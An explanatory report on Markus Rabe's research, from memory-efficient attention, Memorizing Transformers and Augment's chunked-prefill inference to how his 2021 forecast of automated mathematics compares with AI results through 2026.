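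Dao and colleagues compared FlashAttention with Rabe and Staats's method in an appendix. Both methods work in blocks and recompute the table during training instead of storing it. Rabe and Staats had minimized the total memory in use, while FlashAttention minimizes memory reads and writes, which made it two to four times faster than the usual method. FlashAttention also updates one running output instead of storing a result for every chunk, so in this respect it is closer to the one-key-at-a-time algorithm above than to Rabe and Staats's chunked code. For training, Dao and colleagues worked out the derivatives by hand, which avoids some of the recomputation.

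In a later version of their paper, Rabe and Staats wrote that they had not seen the same gains because the usual method already balances arithmetic and memory traffic well on TPUs. The description in Rabe's biography at Augment, "a precursor to Flash Attention", is therefore fair as long as one does not credit him with the speedup. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), the FlashAttention family still computes exact attention, with memory that grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but its computing time still grows with the square of that length.

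### A memory for lemmas and definitions

A language model normally learns a fact by adjusting its weights over many thousands of training steps, but if the fact is in its input, it can use it immediately through attention. *Memorizing Transformers* (2022), by Yuhuai Wu, Rabe, DeLesley Hutchins and Christian Szegedy, extended attention to text far outside the model's normal context window.

Their model reads a long document in pieces of 512 tokens. After each piece, it stores the keys and values in an external memory, which held up to 262,000 tokens in the largest experiments. One layer of the network, usually the ninth of twelve, can search this memory. For each query, it finds the 32 stored keys that match best and applies attention to their values. It then combines the result with ordinary attention over the nearby text:

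$$\text{output} = g \cdot \text{memory} + (1-g)\cdot \text{nearby text}$$

The model learns a separate value of g, between 0 and 1, for each of the layer's attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel. Most heads ended up relying almost entirely on the memory.

Unlike Rabe and Staats's method, this is an approximation, since it uses only 32 of the stored keys. It works because a key's weight depends exponentially on its score. A key that scores 10 points below the best one gets about 1/22,000 of the best key's weight, so leaving it out changes little unless there are very many such keys. *Human-inspired Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (2024) gives the formulas for the approximation.

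To reduce the computation needed for training, the model reuses stored keys and values instead of recomputing them. They go slightly out of date as training changes the network, which sometimes made training with a very large memory unstable. Wu and colleagues avoided this by training with a smaller memory first and enlarging it later.

They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. All the models in this table could also attend directly to the previous 512 tokens:

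| Type of text | No memory | 8,192 tokens | 65,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 2.67 | 2.37 | 2.31 |
| Code | 2.26 | 2.03 | 1.87 |
| Isabelle proofs | 2.46 | 2.08 | 2.06 |
| Books | 12.34 | 11.93 | 11.62 |
| Long web pages | 15.38 | 14.04 | 14.04 |

Most of the gain came from the first 8,192 tokens of memory, though code clearly benefited from more. On mathematics papers, a model with a memory of that size matched an ordinary model with five times as many parameters. The memory slowed training. For a model with about 200 million parameters, a step took 0.2 seconds without memory, 0.25 with the smaller memory and 0.6 with the larger one. Memory could also be added to an existing model. After extra training equal to 4% of its original training, a model with a billion parameters closed 85% of the gap to one trained with memory from the start.

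In the Isabelle experiments, this let a model use a new lemma. The researchers joined the files of each theory in order, so that lemmas came before the proofs that used them. At token 29,721 of one theory, the model had to complete the name `markov_inequality`. Its search returned token 8,088, inside the statement of that lemma, more than 21,000 tokens earlier and far outside the model's local context. The model had stored the lemma in memory when it read it, so its weights did not have to change. If somebody added a new definition to a theory, the model could refer to it later in the same document.

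Wu and colleagues checked ten predictions of lemma names by hand, and in eight of them the model had looked up the body of the right lemma. This resembles premise selection, for which DeepHOL needed a separately trained scoring network. However, the experiments tested how well the model predicted the text of proofs, not whether it could prove more theorems. The benefit also came mostly from a small share of tokens, mainly rare ones such as names, citations and functions.

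### Long inputs and short outputs

For the code experiments, Wu and colleagues had joined all the files of each software project into one document. The longest document had over nine million tokens. Augment Code also aimed to give its models access to a whole project. In Augment's blog post *Rethinking LLM inference* (14 November 2024), Rabe and his colleague Carl Case explained how the company ran its models.

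The right next line of code can depend on other files, documentation and libraries, so a code completion request usually contains many thousands of tokens, while the answer often has only a few dozen. In Augment's internal tests, predictions kept improving as the input grew well beyond 10,000 tokens. Existing software for running models mostly targeted chat, where a question typically has about 100 tokens and the answer several hundred.

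A model handles input and output differently. It can process many input tokens at once, because it has all of them from the start. It has to produce output one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before. This second phase, called decoding, uses a GPU badly. For every step, the GPU must load the model's weights from its memory, which takes the same time whether the step processes one token or hundreds. The arithmetic, by contrast, grows with the number of tokens. At some batch size, the two take equally long, and Rabe and Case used 512 tokens as their example. Below that size, the share of the GPU's computing capacity in use is roughly

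$$\frac{\text{tokens in the batch}}{512}$$

A step that decodes one token takes about as long as one that processes 512 tokens, so it uses only about 0.2% of the capacity. The traditional solution, grouping users' decoding steps together, only raises this to about 2% with ten users.

Augment instead filled each batch with tokens from requests in both phases. Ten requests that are decoding might contribute one token each, and an eleventh that has just arrived could contribute 502 tokens of its input. The resulting 512-token batch uses nearly all of the GPU's capacity. The ten users get their next token about as soon as they would have anyway, and the new request makes progress too. Much larger batches would use the GPU only slightly better, and they would slow everyone down because each request gets only one output token per batch.

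Rabe and Case wrote that the academic literature had "recently caught on" to this approach, which researchers call chunked prefill. They praised several papers, including *SARATHI* (2023), which describes splitting long inputs into chunks and filling up each batch with decoding steps. *SARATHI* came out 15 months before the blog post, but the post gives no date for Augment's system, so it does not establish who was first.

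Small batches also let the system cancel outdated requests quickly. Augment sent a new request at every keystroke, sometimes only 50 milliseconds after the last one, which made the previous request pointless. The system could cancel a request after any batch and reuse the work already done if the new request began with the same text. Rabe and Case also described more conventional improvements, such as 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of calculations on newer GPUs. Augment worked with Colfax International to adapt FlashAttention-3, a later version of Dao's method, to its needs.

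The company reported these speeds in November 2024:

- With 10,000 tokens of input to Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, the first output token came in less than 300 milliseconds. The best figure Augment cited for other services was around 1,000.
- With 30,000 tokens of input to a smaller Llama model, eight Nvidia H100 GPUs handled almost ten requests per second, against fewer than five for the alternatives.
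- Augment's own code completions took less than 220 milliseconds in total, with GPU utilization above 25%.

The comparison with competitors is only rough, because their figures came from blog posts by two other companies rather than side-by-side tests by Augment, and one of the systems ran on AMD chips.

### The move to Anthropic

Rabe has since joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The alumni page of the Chair for Verification and Synthesis of Reactive Systems doesn't give his job title or the date of the move. He presumably moved between November 2024, when he was at Augment, and July 2026, when the copy of the page was made. His dblp entry does not narrow this down. It was last updated in October 2025, but it still listed his affiliation as Google, and its most recent paper was *Baldur*, from 2023.

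## How soon did he expect AI to do mathematics, and how has that forecast held up?

In 2021, when they were both at Google, Rabe and Szegedy wrote a paper for CADE, the main conference on automated reasoning. *Towards the Automatic Mathematician* described where they hoped their research would lead. DeepHOL could only prove statements that people gave it. The system they hoped for would form its own conjectures, prove them and publish the results without human help. Mathematicians would also be able to talk to it as they would to a colleague.

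### What stood in the way

Rabe and Szegedy named several obstacles. Neural networks needed better designs. Training data was scarce, because people had formalized only a tiny part of mathematics. A trained network also needed a way to use newly proved theorems, since retraining it for each one would take far too much computation. Memorizing Transformers, a year later, was one attempt to solve this last problem.

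Another obstacle was that nobody knew how to tell a computer which statements are interesting. Rewarding one network for inventing problems that another finds hard can fail to solve this. Rabe and Szegedy's example is SHA256, a standard function that turns any file into a 256-bit number. Computing the number is quick, but the only known way to find a file that produces a given number is to try about $2^{256}$ files. The first network can therefore get stuck on puzzles of the form "find a file whose SHA256 value is this number". It will never run out of them, and the other network will never solve one, so neither learns any mathematics.

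They looked to ordinary mathematical writing for a solution. Textbooks and papers record what mathematicians have found worth defining and proving, so a system that learns from them has some guide to what matters. Szegedy had already argued in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that what counts as interesting depends on context and changes over time. He warned that a system that built its own definitions without reading human mathematics would produce "alien mathematics" that people could hardly decipher.

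### A forecast without a year

Rabe and Szegedy compared their expectations with a survey of machine learning researchers from May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) reported when the respondents expected AI to reach various milestones. The mathematics milestone required a system to come up with theorems publishable in top journals and prove them "routinely and autonomously". Only 31 people answered this question. Their median was 43.4 years, or late 2059 counting from the survey, though Rabe and Szegedy placed it in the 2060s. They expected to succeed on a "much shorter time frame" but did not give a year, which makes their forecast hard to get wrong, since even success in 2040 would have satisfied it.

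Szegedy had made a bolder forecast on his own in 2019. He predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning "in the next decade", so by 2029, and that the best way to get there was to build a superhuman mathematician first. In the version published in 2020, he thanked Rabe as one of his close collaborators, but Szegedy was the only author.

Most experts remained far more cautious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey with a much larger group in the fall of 2023, after the release of GPT-4. The forecast for theorems publishable in top journals was now 22 years, or about 2045. For long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, it was 27 years. Respondents estimated only when this would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced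 labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

Specialists who followed AI closely made similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that domain experts and forecasters with excellent records had both underestimated progress on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet at 3:1 that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts. At those odds, he would break even if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding. That July he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and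 Math* (2026).

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems. A year later, several systems had perfect scores. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions, chosen so that the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. Quanta Magazine reported in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

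In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than that.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space at each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, one can always recover the input from the output. In Alpöge's example, the determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different inputs give the same output, as Roytburg (2026) explained in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and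 very unsettling change'*.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The best-known result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The interesting zeros all lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and under the Riemann hypothesis they all lie on the line at 1/2. Mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that there are none above 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8. The usual estimate for the number of primes below x is therefore off by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give roughly $x^{1/2}$. For x = 10²⁴, these bounds are roughly 10²¹ and 10¹². Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

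Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein later used his own computer checks to confirm both this proof and a version of only 76,000 lines. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the experts of 2023 had forecast 27 years, but it took three.

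### Routine, autonomous and publishable

AI met the 2016 survey's standard of quality in May, but the survey's definition also required a mathematician that works regularly and alone. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, judged the Erdős result to be up to the standard of the strongest journals, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) rated at least three results from the October release as Fields Medal level.

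In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave AI a 20% chance of writing a paper from scratch that year that could appear in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By August, its *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) considered the prediction beaten "in spirit", but other people doubted that AI agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without an ordinary paper, and the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one could check the counterexample, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." The kind of colleague that Rabe and Szegedy imagined would be able to explain the result in that way.

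The amount of work AI does alone varies. AI produced the Erdős result autonomously. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, so outsiders cannot judge how much help the other prompts gave. The partial result on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, and presumably took much more computation. The approach to the Riemann hypothesis was a collaboration. Alpöge, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, described guiding it until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

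OpenAI's model proves publishable theorems routinely in the sense that it has done so hundreds of times, though it fails on most of the problems it tries. When OpenAI published ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that it did not disclose how many attempts had failed. In October, OpenAI disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372 of them, or 9%. It counted 63% of those 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems tried. These were open problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve, so a mathematician who solved 6% of them would be exceptional. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

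Counts across the whole field show a similar pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. AI also does more than find counterexamples, despite what the Erdős and Jacobian results might suggest. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

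### Who chooses the theorems?

AI has not clearly met the survey's remaining condition, that the system come up with the theorems itself. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) pointed out that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had been answers to questions that Erdős had asked. Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture, OpenAI supplied the 4,000 problems, and Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, told Roytburg in July that machines were "abysmal" at asking questions, and that theirs were boring, obviously true or obviously false.

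This is the problem behind the SHA256 puzzles. AI systems do invent statements during a proof. The partial result on the zeta function, for example, needed a new kind of sieve, a technique for counting primes. But a lemma is worth proving if it helps prove the theorem at hand, which is much easier to judge than whether a new theory is worth studying. Rabe's experiment with hidden formulas had also used the easier test, counting how often DeepHOL reused a guessed theorem.

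The forecast has held up well on most of what the survey asked for. Within five years of the 2021 paper, and more than three decades before the survey's median date, AI met the survey's standard of quality and could work without supervision on many problems. The milestone remains open under the survey's full wording, as does Rabe and Szegedy's vision of a system that forms its own conjectures. Szegedy's more exact forecast also looks good for mathematics, three years before its deadline. He had predicted that mathematicians would move from solving puzzles to "posing interesting questions" and giving high-level direction, which fairly describes Alpöge's part in the proof.

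### Did it happen the way they expected?

Rabe and Szegedy were less accurate about how AI would come to do mathematics. They thought, with good reason, that autoformalization would first need a very strong theorem prover. Mathematical texts skip steps and leave assumptions unstated, and a program with several candidate translations needs some way to discard the bad ones. In 2019, Szegedy proposed trying to prove or refute each candidate. With a weak prover, the system would reject correct translations it couldn't prove, and it would stop learning.

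Rabe's own work with Wu and others undermined this expectation a year later, when Codex translated a quarter of a set of competition problems perfectly without any prover. The translations then improved a prover, the reverse of the expected order. Codex had been trained broadly on ordinary text and code, and this kind of training made up for the shortage of formal data. The Olympiad models of 2025 wrote their proofs in plain language, and the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was general-purpose.

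In this respect, Rabe and Szegedy were right to trust ordinary mathematical writing, which has proved even more useful than they expected. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, recognized a favorite trick from Sauer's own papers in two of the October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". The models can also build on theorems too new to be in their training data. OpenAI's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions depends on two other new results from the same release. The problem asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions.

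The 2021 expectation was closer to the truth for translating whole proofs than for translating statements. In September 2026, Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. That is about 100,000 lines per page. Most of them presumably prove background results that the original could cite or steps that it left to the reader, and supplying those takes a strong prover. But the prover didn't have to be a separate program that came first, because one general model can now both translate and prove. Szegedy had argued in 2019 that it would be easier to train a system to reason and formalize together than to do either alone.

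Formal proof has ended up mattering most as a check on the results. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) compares a system that writes 100 papers a day with a small rate of errors to one that writes ten a year with formally verified proofs. It argues that the second is more useful, because mathematicians build on earlier theorems and a single false one can invalidate everything that depends on it. The October release had errors of this kind. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

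Even with a Lean proof, people still have to check that the formal statement means what it should, and nobody had yet done this for the whole release when Leech and colleagues wrote about it. But this is much less work than refereeing the proof. The paper on the zeta function has 199 pages, while its formal statement has nine lines and uses the standard Lean definition of the function. For the Riemann hypothesis, the alternative would have been to referee a quarter of a million pages. Most of these results may have come from plain-language reasoning, but without Lean, checking the largest would have taken years.

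A correct proof can be of little use to people who don't understand it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expected that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 solutions could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He saw this as a reason to keep human understanding at the center of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

### Rabe's other public statements

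Rabe also gave an invited talk in 2021 on progress in automated theorem proving, *From Hammer to Scalpel*, at a workshop on mathematical reasoning and general AI at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. In this field, a "hammer" is a proof-finding tool like Sledgehammer. Rabe has made no known public statement on how his 2021 forecast has turned out, or on AI safety or governance.
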